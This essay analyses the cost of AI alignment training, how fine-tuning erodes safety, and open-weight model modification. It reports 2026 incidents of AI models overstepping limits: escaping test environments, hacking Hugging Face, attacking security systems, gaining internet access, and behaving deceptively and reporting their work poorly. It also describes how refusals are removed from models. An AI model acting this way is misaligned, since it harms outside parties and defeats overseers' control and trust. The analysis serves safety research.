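Both estimates cover only the release of ChatGPT. Experience with RLHF may also have helped developers build RLVR, which they now use mainly to raise ability. Developers might have built RLVR without that experience, since Christiano says the team he credits with ChatGPT was led by a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3. DeepSeek's R1-Zero also shows that RLVR can work without any preference training first. The total acceleration could still be larger than Christiano's estimate of a few days, but there is no good way to measure it.

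### Whether it gives false assurance

RLHF rewards answers that people like, so it can teach a model to avoid whatever looks bad to them. Christiano accepts that some things look fine and are actually bad, but disputes that RLHF therefore stops people from finding deeper solutions. Researchers can still train models without it, or train them with a weak judge and have a stronger one check the results. He also argues that without RLHF, companies would have covered up the same faults with cruder fixes.

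The events of 2026 give the critics better evidence than they had in 2023. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI then built a simulated version of the situation to see whether a model given very hard tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests with its production safeguards switched off. Polite and helpful answers in ordinary use had evidently shown little about how such models would behave as agents.

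The newer GPT-6 Astra made no such attempts, and OpenAI called it its most aligned model to date. But Britain's AI Security Institute found that Astra sometimes acted outside its assigned task in other simulated tests, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026). So a perfect score on a test designed around one known failure gives limited reassurance about others.

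Christiano's reply also partly holds up. Once the problem was obvious, OpenAI began training models to be more honest about their actions, improved its reward models and applied alignment training at more stages. However, it did much of this work only in response to an attack on a real company. The danger of false assurance seems to come mainly from testing too narrowly, and cheap training makes that worse only if developers take it as a reason to test less.

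### The pauses and the shelved release

Leike had warned that if alignment couldn't keep up with capabilities, developers would have to slow down or pause, which would be very difficult to coordinate. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed down without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Smaller-scale training continued, but the company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August while it strengthened its safeguards and looked for more evidence that its models were aligned. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure.

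The cost of a delay can be roughly estimated from the chips it leaves idle. Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4.5 was trained on at least 40,000 H100s. If a pause left that many idle for two weeks, the lost time would be worth about $27 million at $2 per GPU-hour, about 200 times the cost of all the DPO compute for Olmo 3, including experiments. OpenAI could presumably use many of its chips for other work during the pause, so its actual loss may have been smaller. But the $27 million excludes staff time and any revenue lost by releasing later.

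Much of this cost came from security rather than alignment. OpenAI isolated its training systems from the internet and from each other, and expanded the monitoring of its models' reasoning and actions. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute being monitored. These measures limit the damage a badly behaved model can do, but they don't make it behave better. They count as part of the alignment tax only in the sense that a developer with more trustworthy models would need fewer of them. OpenAI hopes future models will be aligned well enough never to trigger the monitoring it uses for released models.

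Another pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. This delay is also better evidence of the cost of containing models than of the cost of aligning them.

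Anthropic's position changed during the summer. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic still insisted its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. This was narrower than stopping a whole training run, and its cost is unknown.

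The clearest example of an alignment tax is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model failed alignment tests, including tests of honesty. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, said the model did not stay within its permissions reliably enough and had problems with how it reported its work to users. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in s2pmag's *OpenAI abandonne GPT-6.1 Astra*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in some internal tests.

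Origo connects the failure to OpenAI's decision to design the model to work more independently and keep going when it met an obstacle. In tests, the model sometimes went too far. Training it to stop sooner might make it less useful on difficult tasks. OpenAI would then face a performance tax as well as a delay, and more compute might not remove either.

OpenAI has not lost everything it spent on the model, because it can use the same base model for further training. If a run of preference training eventually fixes the problem, that run could be quite cheap. OpenAI may spend most of its time working out why the model misbehaves, trying different remedies and checking that they work outside the original tests. Cheaper training would let it try more remedies, but it would still have to decide which tests to run and when to trust the results.

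The delays also qualify the adoption argument. OpenAI accepted a substantial alignment tax while it was competing with Anthropic and both companies were preparing to go public. But its models had just attacked another company, so carrying on as before would also have been damaging. A developer whose models had not yet caused an obvious incident would have less reason to accept the same delay.

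## How further training weakens alignment, and the cost of restoring it

Companies and researchers often train an aligned model further on a task of their own, such as summarising messages or writing database queries. This can make the model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, even if the new data contains nothing harmful and nobody wanted the change. Preventing most of this loss of alignment usually takes very little compute, but the person adapting the model has to know about the risk.

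### How much a harmless task can undo

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, trained the chat versions of two open-weight models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 1.1 7B, on three harmless datasets. These covered conversation summaries (SAMSum), database queries and school mathematics. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after the training and had GPT-4 judge the answers.

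In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) aligned Llama 2 base models themselves, because Meta has not published its alignment data. They used 52,000 general conversations and about 7,700 safety examples. They then trained the aligned models on SAMSum or on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 ordinary instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully.

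| Study | Model | Task data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | Summaries | 1.5% | 23.4% |
| | | Database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% |
| | | Mathematics | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| | Gemma 1.1 7B | Summaries | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| | | Database queries | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| | | Mathematics | 1.8% | 2.9% |
| Hsiung and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Summaries | 3.3% | 29.7% |
| | | General instructions | 3.3% | 32.3% |
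| | Llama 2 13B | Summaries | 9.0% | 53.3% |
| | | General instructions | 9.0% | 38.0% |

Training on summaries had nearly the same effect on Llama 2 7B in both studies, although they used different alignment data and judges. Gemma hardly changed on any task, so the loss of alignment is not inevitable. It is unclear why the two models differ so much.

Hsiung and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with no safety data, which provides a baseline for estimating how much alignment survived. That model answered 63.3 per cent of the requests harmfully at first and 55.3 per cent after training on Alpaca. Compared with this baseline, the safety data lowered the rate of harmful answers by 60 percentage points before the Alpaca training and by 23 points after it, so training on harmless instructions removed about three-fifths of the benefit.

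Hsiung and colleagues mainly asked whether alignment wears off faster when the safety examples resemble the task data. They used the model's internal representations to measure similarity, then built separate safety sets from the examples most similar to the task data, the least similar, and a random selection. The least similar sets produced safer models in all eight comparisons on harmless tasks, by up to 10.3 points. The researchers suggest that alignment learned from a narrow range of examples is easier to overwrite with similar examples.

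The effect may be smaller than the 10.3-point gap, which came from 13-billion-parameter models whose average scores already differed by 6.3 points before the task training. With Alpaca, the random sets also did worse than the most similar ones in three of four comparisons, which the explanation doesn't predict.

Refusing harmful requests is only part of alignment. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, measured 15 kinds of behaviour, including truthfulness, agreeing with users who are wrong, and expressed preferences for power. They adapted four models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, to mathematics and programming. SFT moved the scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points and RLVR by 1.53. About as many scores improved as worsened. (That balance is approximate, because the study seems to count a model's willingness to accept modification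 as a bad result.)

Task training therefore changes alignment unevenly, so a company can't assume that a model is otherwise unchanged because it still refuses harmful requests. Stopping early may not prevent the decline. During SFT on mathematics, one 3-billion-parameter model's score for following precise instructions fell 7.4 points by the first check and 11.8 points by the end.

RLVR's advantage is somewhat uncertain. The SFT runs used learning rates two to four times higher, which alone would change the models more, and Elcock and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

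### Alignment in the first few tokens

Llama 2 7B Chat began 96 per cent of its answers to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues argue that safety training mainly teaches a model to open with such phrases, and leaves its predictions for the rest of the answer close to those of the base model.

To test this, they took base models without safety training and began each answer with a refusal. When the answer started with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent for Llama and from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent for Gemma. The pre-training data evidently contained enough refusals for the base models to continue one sensibly. Qi and colleagues also compared the predictions of aligned and base models at each position in a set of harmful answers. The predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than later.

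Ordinary alignment training does little to teach a model more than this. The example answers people write don't start helping with a harmful request and then switch to refusing. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely responds to such requests in any other way, so the reward model has few bad continuations to penalise. Later training on summaries may then teach the model to start the task straight away, and without the opening words of a refusal, it no longer refuses.

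The best evidence for this explanation comes from experiments that changed the training. When Qi and colleagues limited how much training on summaries could change Llama's predictions for the first five tokens of an answer, its rate of harmful answers rose to only 3.2 per cent, instead of 23.4. In another experiment, they trained the aligned model on 256 examples of answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions. The model then lost less of its safety when trained further on harmless data. It also became slightly less useful, winning 49.5 per cent of comparisons with a reference model, down from 51.8.

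The explanation fits refusals better than other behaviour. Following an instruction about length or format depends on the whole answer, so changes to the first few tokens probably don't explain the 11.8-point drop that Elcock and colleagues found. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety alignment of current models as shallow, but it cites the 2024 paper for this, so this adds little independent support.

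### The pull of pre-training

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a broader explanation, which they call elasticity. They treat a language model as a way of compressing text, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space. A model has limited capacity and uses most of it for the largest dataset. Further training then damages what the model learned from small datasets much faster than what it learned from large ones. Their theorem puts this as

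dγ<sub>2</sub>/dl = Θ(k · dγ<sub>1</sub>/dl), where k = |D<sub>1</sub>| / |D<sub>2</sub>| and l = |D<sub>3</sub>| / |D<sub>2</sub>|

D<sub>1</sub> is the pre-training data, D<sub>2</sub> the alignment data and D<sub>3</sub> a small amount of later data. γ<sub>1</sub> and γ<sub>2</sub> measure how badly the model compresses the first two datasets, and Θ means that the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens of pre-training data and 2 billion of SFT data, k is 7,500. As later data is added, the model's fit to the SFT data would worsen thousands of times faster than its fit to the pre-training data.

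That number isn't a forecast, because the theorem treats the model as if it learned all three datasets together, while developers train on them in sequence. The theorem also assumes that the data follows a particular statistical distribution, an assumption that Ji and colleagues name as their main theoretical limitation.

Their experiments offer some support. They saved three versions of a model during SFT and trained each to imitate another's answers. Moving back towards an earlier version gave a lower training loss than moving forward in all 27 comparisons, though some of the differences were tiny. The earlier versions' answers may just have been easier to imitate.

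Ji and colleagues then trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, followed by up to 2,000 negative ones. Models that had seen more positive reviews started out more positive, but their positivity fell faster and ended lower. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pre-training. They found the same pattern with safe and unsafe answers.

The later data in these tests directly opposed the earlier training, so the tests provide only indirect evidence about harmless tasks. The results from Hsiung and colleagues differ in one important way, because the model with more alignment data lost slightly less safety in later training (29 points against 35). After training on Alpaca, their 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 32.3 per cent of the time if it had learned from all 7,700 safety examples, and 56.3 per cent if it had learned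 from a random 1,000.

### Whether the small share of compute is to blame

These studies give reasons to doubt that alignment is fragile mainly because it takes such a small share of a model's training compute. None of them varied that share while keeping everything else the same, so they can't show for certain whether it is the main cause.

Elasticity depends on the amount of data. Training ten times on the same examples would use ten times the compute without enlarging the alignment dataset. The content of the examples also matters, since training on 256 unusual ones made Llama's refusals more durable and took almost no compute. Timing may matter too, because Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, found that adding safety judgements to the pre-training text of 1.7-billion-parameter models reduced the later loss of alignment.

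The compute used for the later task is also a poor predictor of how much alignment changes. RLVR on mathematics changed alignment less than SFT did, even though it processed about 14 times as many answers, judging by the batch sizes and number of steps that Elcock and colleagues report.

More safety data helped in experiments by Hsiung and colleagues, so alignment training is probably fragile partly because it is done on a small scale. But a developer might gain less from spending ten times as much on the same kind of refusals than from changing the examples.

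### Mixing safety examples back in

The simplest repair is to include safety examples in the task data. Hsiung and colleagues added 3 per cent to each dataset using examples built by Bianchi and colleagues, or roughly 480 examples for SAMSum and 1,560 for Alpaca. If the safety examples are about as long as the task examples, this adds about 3 per cent to the compute.

When the 7-billion-parameter model had been trained on summaries, restoring its alignment cut its rate of harmful answers from 29.7 to 2.7 per cent, slightly below the rate before that training. The quality of its summaries did not suffer. When the model had been trained on Alpaca, the rate fell only from 32.3 to 21.7 per cent, and general quality fell from 5.96 to 5.66 out of 10. Alpaca's effect may be harder to counteract because it trains the model to comply with instructions of every kind.

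Hsiung and colleagues also tested attaching a secret phrase to the safety examples, so that the model learns to associate the phrase with safe answers. Adding only 1 per cent of these examples brought the rate for Alpaca down to 3.7 per cent, but quality fell to 5.26. The protection depends on the phrase being present when the model is used, so the method mainly suits companies that run the model themselves.

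The choice of safety examples can matter more than their number. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) removed answers labelled unsafe from a public safety dataset, BeaverTails, and mixed the rest into the training data for several harmless tasks. With this data, 31.6 per cent of Llama 3 8B's answers were harmful, compared with 6.3 per cent without any safety data. Hsiung and colleagues had successfully used prompts from the same dataset with new answers from Llama 2 Chat, so the original answers were probably the problem.

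### Regenerating the alignment data

The original alignment data would be a safer choice, but developers rarely release it. Fang and colleagues instead had each model write requests like those it had learned to refuse, across 38 subjects, and answer them. They removed duplicates and irrelevant requests, then used another model to find unsafe answers, which they replaced with refusals. This took about 13 minutes per model on one H100, or 43 cents at $2 an hour. The data can be reused for other tasks.

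They replaced 10 per cent of the task examples with this data, so the training itself took about as long as before. The table shows the share of harmful answers, averaged over four safety tests. The figures for after training are also averaged over five tasks.

| Model | Before task training | After, no safety data | After, with regenerated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
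| Llama 3 8B | 3.7% | 6.3% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.4% | 16.4% | 10.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.3% | 45.5% | 13.7% |

Every model ended up safer than before the task training. For Olmo 2, the only one of the four with published alignment data, the regenerated examples worked about as well as the originals (0.5 against 0.6 per cent).

For Llama 3, most of the improvement came from correcting the unsafe answers. Using the model's own examples without correction reduced harmful answers only from 6.3 to 5.9 per cent. The method is therefore as much additional safety training as restoration, which explains how it could improve on the starting point.

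Accuracy on the tasks usually fell by less than a point. Mistral lost more, including 4.2 points on medical questions and 9.3 on a pronoun test, though its pronoun results varied widely between runs. Fang and colleagues did not measure whether the models refused more harmless requests. One request that Llama 3 had agreed to was for a murder scene in a crime novel, which many writers could reasonably want. Training the model to refuse such requests could make it less useful without affecting its math score.

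Adding more of the data did not always help. When Fang and colleagues raised its share from 10 to 30 per cent, the rate of harmful answers from a Llama 3 model trained on mathematics rose from 0.9 to 8.1 per cent on one safety test.

### Constraining the updates

Another approach needs no safety data, because it limits how far training can move the model. Qi and colleagues replaced the usual SFT loss for each token with

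−(2/β<sub>t</sub>) log σ( β<sub>t</sub> log [ π(y<sub>t</sub>) / π<sub>aligned</sub>(y<sub>t</sub>) ] )

As in the DPO formula, π comes from the model being trained and π<sub>aligned</sub> from a frozen copy of the original, but here each is the probability of a single token. As the model moves away from the copy, it learns less from that token, and a larger β<sub>t</sub> makes this happen sooner. The researchers set β<sub>t</sub> at 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. If the model comes to rate the third token ten times as probable as the original did, that token has only 2 per cent of its normal influence on training, while a token after the fifth would still have 89 per cent.

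On summaries, constrained SFT kept nearly all of Llama's improvement, scoring 50.1 compared with 51.7 for ordinary SFT (the original model scored 25.5). It lost more in mathematics, where ordinary SFT raised accuracy from 25.5 to 41.7 per cent but the constrained version reached only 37.4, losing about a quarter of the gain. Harmful answers were 2.0 per cent with the constraint and 3.3 per cent without it, so the constraint prevented a fairly small loss of safety but noticeably reduced usefulness.

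Elcock and colleagues applied a penalty to the whole answer. At its strongest setting, the penalty cut the average change in alignment scores from 4.68 to 2.29 points in two 3-billion-parameter models. It also undid some beneficial changes, because it pulls the model towards its earlier behaviour whether that behaviour was good or bad.

Because of the frozen copy, both methods use as much compute per token as DPO, a third more than ordinary SFT. Training an 8-billion-parameter model for one pass over 16,000 conversations of 200 tokens each would take about eight and a half minutes on an H100 at the Olmo team's pre-training speed, compared with six and a half for ordinary SFT.

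### Who has to remember

The person adapting the model may not notice that it has become less safe. Llama's score for summaries doubled in the same training run that raised its harmful answers from 1.5 to 23.4 per cent, so a team that tested only the summaries would have seen only an improvement. A basic safety check is cheap. Grading 330 answers would cost about $10 at GPT-4's 2023 price of about 3 cents a judgement. Checking all 15 kinds of behaviour that Elcock and colleagues measured would take considerably more work.

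Companies that fine-tune models for customers could protect alignment automatically. Qi and colleagues suggest building their constraint into fine-tuning services. Hsiung and colleagues propose that providers keep several aligned versions of a model and choose the one whose safety data least resembles the customer's data. Cheap alignment training makes it more practical to keep several versions, though the provider would have to test each one.

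People who download an open-weight model have no provider to do this for them. Hsiung and colleagues also advise developers to keep alignment data private so that others can't use it to deliberately weaken the model's alignment, but that makes it harder for well-meaning users to restore it. Developers could instead release a small, tested set of safety examples with each model, though users would still have to include it every time they trained the model on something new.

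## Who can make safe or unsafe versions of a model

People who fine-tune a model for their own work usually weaken its alignment by accident and would rather keep it. Other people want to remove it or replace it with their own rules. If changing a model's behaviour costs only a few hundred dollars, nearly all of them can afford it, so the low price of alignment training could become a safety concern.

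### The argument about access

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A model's ability comes mainly from pre-training, which few organisations can afford.
2. A later and much cheaper stage of training sets how the model behaves.
3. A developer that publishes a model's weights (its parameters) gives everyone the result of the expensive stage.
4. Therefore, as the later stage gets cheaper, more people can decide how a capable model behaves.

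The conclusion applies to both good and bad changes. A hospital could make a model more cautious about medical advice, and a fraudster could make one that writes scam messages on request.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (OpenAI, 2022) warns that a model that follows instructions better is also easier to misuse. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to do what its user asked, which is as useful to a user with bad intentions as to anyone else. Someone who removes a finished model's refusals but keeps its ability to follow instructions therefore has a more useful tool than the base model.

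Post-training can now be an expensive source of ability too. For the larger Olmo 3 Think model, it would cost about $193,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. This hardly affects the argument, because a developer that publishes the weights of a finished reasoning model also gives away the results of that training.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that developers often describe a model as open when they have shared its weights but not other components, such as the training data. Recipients get the model's abilities but usually not its alignment data, which would be more useful for preserving the model's aligned behaviour than for removing it.

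The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that price is what stops people from changing a model. A lower price makes no difference to people who lack the skill or the hardware, or who don't want to change one.

### What each step costs, and whom it adds

The prices below multiply the GPU-hours that Morrison and colleagues logged for the final Olmo 3 runs by $2.

| Training | GPU-hours | Price |
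|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, 32B | 1,050,287 | $2.1 million |
| Pre-training, 7B | 234,475 | $469,000 |
| All stages specific to Instruct, 32B | 7,128 | $14,000 |
| All stages specific to Instruct, 7B | 4,169 | $8,300 |
| One Instruct DPO run, 32B | 775 | $1,550 |
| One Instruct DPO run, 7B | 225 | $450 |

Starting with somebody else's base model saves the most money. For the 32-billion-parameter version, it cuts the cost from $2.1 million to $14,000, or to about $50,000 if the developer also repeats the SFT on reasoning examples. Choosing the smaller model and doing only DPO cuts the cost to $450, but the developer gets a weaker model with less training.

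At $2.1 million, the likely buyers are companies, governments and well-funded institutes. Experiments and staff make the full cost several times higher. A university research group, a small company or an organised criminal gang could pay $14,000, and a student or hobbyist could often find $450. A further fall to $5 would probably matter less than the earlier falls, because few people have the skill and motive to retrain a model but can't raise $450. The exceptions would include students in poorer countries, where $450 may be more than a month's income.

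These are guesses about budgets, and it would be better to analyze particular groups. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the benefits and drawbacks of publishing weights, recommends that anyone who claims restriction gains time should name the groups affected and list each group's alternatives. The same test is useful for prices. An intelligence service can already pay for any step in the table. A small extremist group may have $450 but nobody who can train a model. A teenager who wants a chatbot without limits can download one that someone else has altered. Cutting the price from $450 to $5 changes little for any of them.

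Counting a person's time also makes the percentage saving smaller. Suppose a hobbyist needs 40 hours to learn the software, prepare examples and test the result, and values that time at $20 an hour. The total cost is $1,250 if the training run costs $450, and $805 if it costs $5. A 99 per cent fall in the price of training therefore reduces the total by only 36 per cent.

Cheaper runs matter more to someone who has no recipe to follow, because they have to experiment. If experiments multiply the cost by about 35, as they did for Olmo's DPO, a $450 run becomes a $15,500 project and a $5 run becomes a $170 one. The lower cost would help a group that wants to align a model in a language with few existing datasets, but also someone with an unusual harmful aim.

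### Skill, hardware and running costs

Training a model takes skill as well as money, but software can replace much of the skill. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a republished NPR article, reports that people can now remove an open-weight model's safeguards in minutes, with little expertise and an inexpensive laptop. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered in one common way, compared with about 600 in 2024.

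An AI security company's chief executive told NPR that some of these models have legitimate uses, such as helping to catch criminals and helping with cybersecurity research. But they run on users' own computers, so the original developer can't see what anyone does with them.

Removing refusals is much simpler than making a model behave well. Someone who wants a model to be honest, or to tell a novelist's question about poison from a poisoner's, still has to choose good examples and test the result. The skill needed to make a careful safe version has therefore probably fallen less than the skill needed to make an unsafe one.

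Hardware is a bigger obstacle for large models. Olmo's 7 billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, which fits on a good gaming card. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so even at one byte each it needs at least nine H100s to run, which cost $18 an hour at $2 per chip. Standard training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so it would need more than 130 H100s. The computing for the equivalent of the $450 run would cost only around $2,400 at the same efficiency, because DeepSeek-V3 activates about five times as many parameters per token as the small Olmo model. But the person would have to rent a large cluster and know how to operate it, unless they used a method that trains only a small part of the model.

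For any given level of ability, hardware doesn't remain an obstacle for long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

The cost of running a model is separate from the one-time cost of changing it, because a person pays for every use. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites one developer's estimate that an hour of assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek. At those prices, a person who switched would save the $450 cost of the training run in about 47 hours of use.

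Running a model on demanding work can cost more than changing it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, more than twice the price of the small DPO run. A cheaper training run would be a minor saving for an attacker with that budget.

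### How much a well-funded modifier gained

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Developers of earlier open models had usually reported how often the published version refused unsafe requests, which gives little idea of how versions modified by other people will behave. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore made deliberately unsafe versions themselves before the release (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

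OpenAI researchers imagined someone who wanted to modify a model and had technical skill, good training systems and a seven-figure budget for GPU time, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They then took that role themselves, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to train the larger model to stop refusing and, in separate versions, to improve at biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI kept these versions private.

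The model almost stopped refusing unsafe requests, and its general ability held up. This supports the premise that behaviour can change separately from ability.

The model's scores rose substantially on several biology tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer and partly because it had practiced searching the web. Still, it beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, on only one of OpenAI's biology tests, by one point, and scored below it on the rest. On outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1.

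The extra training improved cybersecurity performance even less. Scores on the hardest competition problems rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time, which the model's original training was already meant to correct.

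OpenAI classes a model's biological ability as "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. It had placed o3 below that level. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified versions did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity.

The hypothetical modifier's seven-figure budget is at least about half the cost of pre-training the larger Olmo model, and far more than the price of a $450 run. The modest results suggest that the danger depends mostly on the abilities the published model already has, and less on how much a modifier can spend. The exception is specialised biology, where Wallace and colleagues used data that a novice probably wouldn't have had the expertise to assemble.

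The study may have underestimated what someone modifying the model could achieve, because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and the researchers did no further pre-training. But they left the rival open models unmodified, which would make gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. OpenAI was assessing its own product, and the results contributed to its decision to release the model, so an independent replication would be valuable.

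Someone who modifies a model can end up with a very capable one even if the modification adds little. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. The best open and closed models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each adds only a little to what is already available.

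### Whether the result still holds

How long the 2025 result stays reassuring depends on how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Epoch AI have both estimated how long this takes.

| Published | Source | Ability measured | Open models behind by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
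| July 2026 | AISI | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

In AISI's internal tests between January and September 2025, the gap in cybersecurity had been six to ten months, so it narrowed over the following year. The October 2026 figure doesn't necessarily mean the gap has widened again, because Epoch AI used different tests and a newer open model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a more cautious estimate, that closed models lead by less than a year.

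People who modify open models can now probably start with one that is more capable than o3, the closed model that OpenAI used for comparison. On Epoch AI's general index of ability, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and o3 scores 147.3. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6. However, the margins of error for o3 and Kimi overlap, and the index doesn't measure how dangerous a model is.

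OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product released in July 2025, as having High capability in biology. If open models trail closed ones by less than a year in biology too, some may have reached a similar level by the second half of 2026. This is only an inference, because the estimates in the table don't cover biology.

AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cybersecurity capability in April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, they would match these two between August and November. They had not done so by June, when Z.ai released GLM-5.2. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cybersecurity at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

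The delay also gives defenders time to prepare, but The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that defenders now have less time. A particular attacker's delay can differ from the four-month gap between release dates, because the attacker might take a year to use an open model well or might already have access to a closed one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* separates three quantities: the gap between models, the time a person needs to switch models, and the time it takes to mount an attack or a defence.

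Spending more money may therefore still gain a modifier little, although this finding rests on one model. The finding that the modified model falls short of High is probably out of date, because modifiers can now start from much stronger models.

### Whether cheap alignment is to blame

Many developers, including Meta and the Allen Institute for AI, have published base models that never had alignment training. Anyone who wants a model that has not learned to refuse can start with one of those, so the refusals in the finished versions of these models were never much of a barrier. But turning a base model into an assistant takes the kind of cheap training that the argument is about. Bianchi and colleagues found that training on ordinary instructions alone can leave a model willing to follow most malicious ones.

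Publishing a model's weights does more to determine who can change its behavior than the cost of alignment training does. Even if alignment training were free, outsiders couldn't retrain a closed model without its provider's help. If a company published the weights of its best model, thousands of groups could change how that model behaved, even with alignment training still at $14,000. For Olmo, access to the base model cuts an outsider's cost by a factor of about 150. Making the later stages of training ten times cheaper would cut the remaining $14,000 to $1,400, which is useful but much less important.

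Publishing a model also can't be undone, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* emphasises. A developer can release a corrected version later but can't make people use it. The price of alignment training will probably keep falling whatever any one developer does, so a company worried about unsafe versions has far more control over what it publishes than over that price.

Cheap training also lets small groups make safer versions of a model. More than 96 per cent of InstructGPT's training data was in English. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that the model learned the preferences of a specific group, mostly OpenAI's contractors and researchers, rather than human values in general. A university or language community that finds such a model rude, unsafe or useless in its own language could collect 500 examples for about $650 at the 2022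 crowdworker rate and train the model on them for $450. If the training run cost $5, the total would fall from $1,100 to $655. Almost all of the remaining cost would be for the examples, so any further large saving would have to come from making them cheaper.

Open models can help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend against an attack by OpenAI's agents, and that Cisco has released open-weight models that search code for weaknesses. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. The critic's point seems right for organisations with few technical staff, which may not install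 even a free fix.

There is also a political argument for wide access. One developer of software for removing safeguards told NPR that a very small number of companies now decide what is acceptable. He fears that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, their power will become permanent. This is a reason to let many groups shape how models behave, but it doesn't require every version to help with every request. For example, a community can reject a company's rules on politics or sex and still want a model that refuses to help with a bombing.

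As a compromise, the provider of a closed model can let customers fine-tune it on the provider's servers, while rejecting dangerous training data, testing the result and withdrawing it if something goes wrong. The number of people who can make an unsafe version then depends much more on the provider's checks than on the price of training. These controls also stop customers from making improvements that the provider doesn't allow. Closed models are still not reliably safe. People have gotten them to answer harmful requests by wording the requests cleverly, and have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence.

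### One unsafe copy and many safe ones

Once someone puts an unsafe version of a model online, other people can copy it for free. Safety is harder to spread, because anyone who adapts the model can weaken its alignment. If 100 groups adapt a model, and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of keeping it safe, the chance that all 100 versions stay safe is about 37 per cent.

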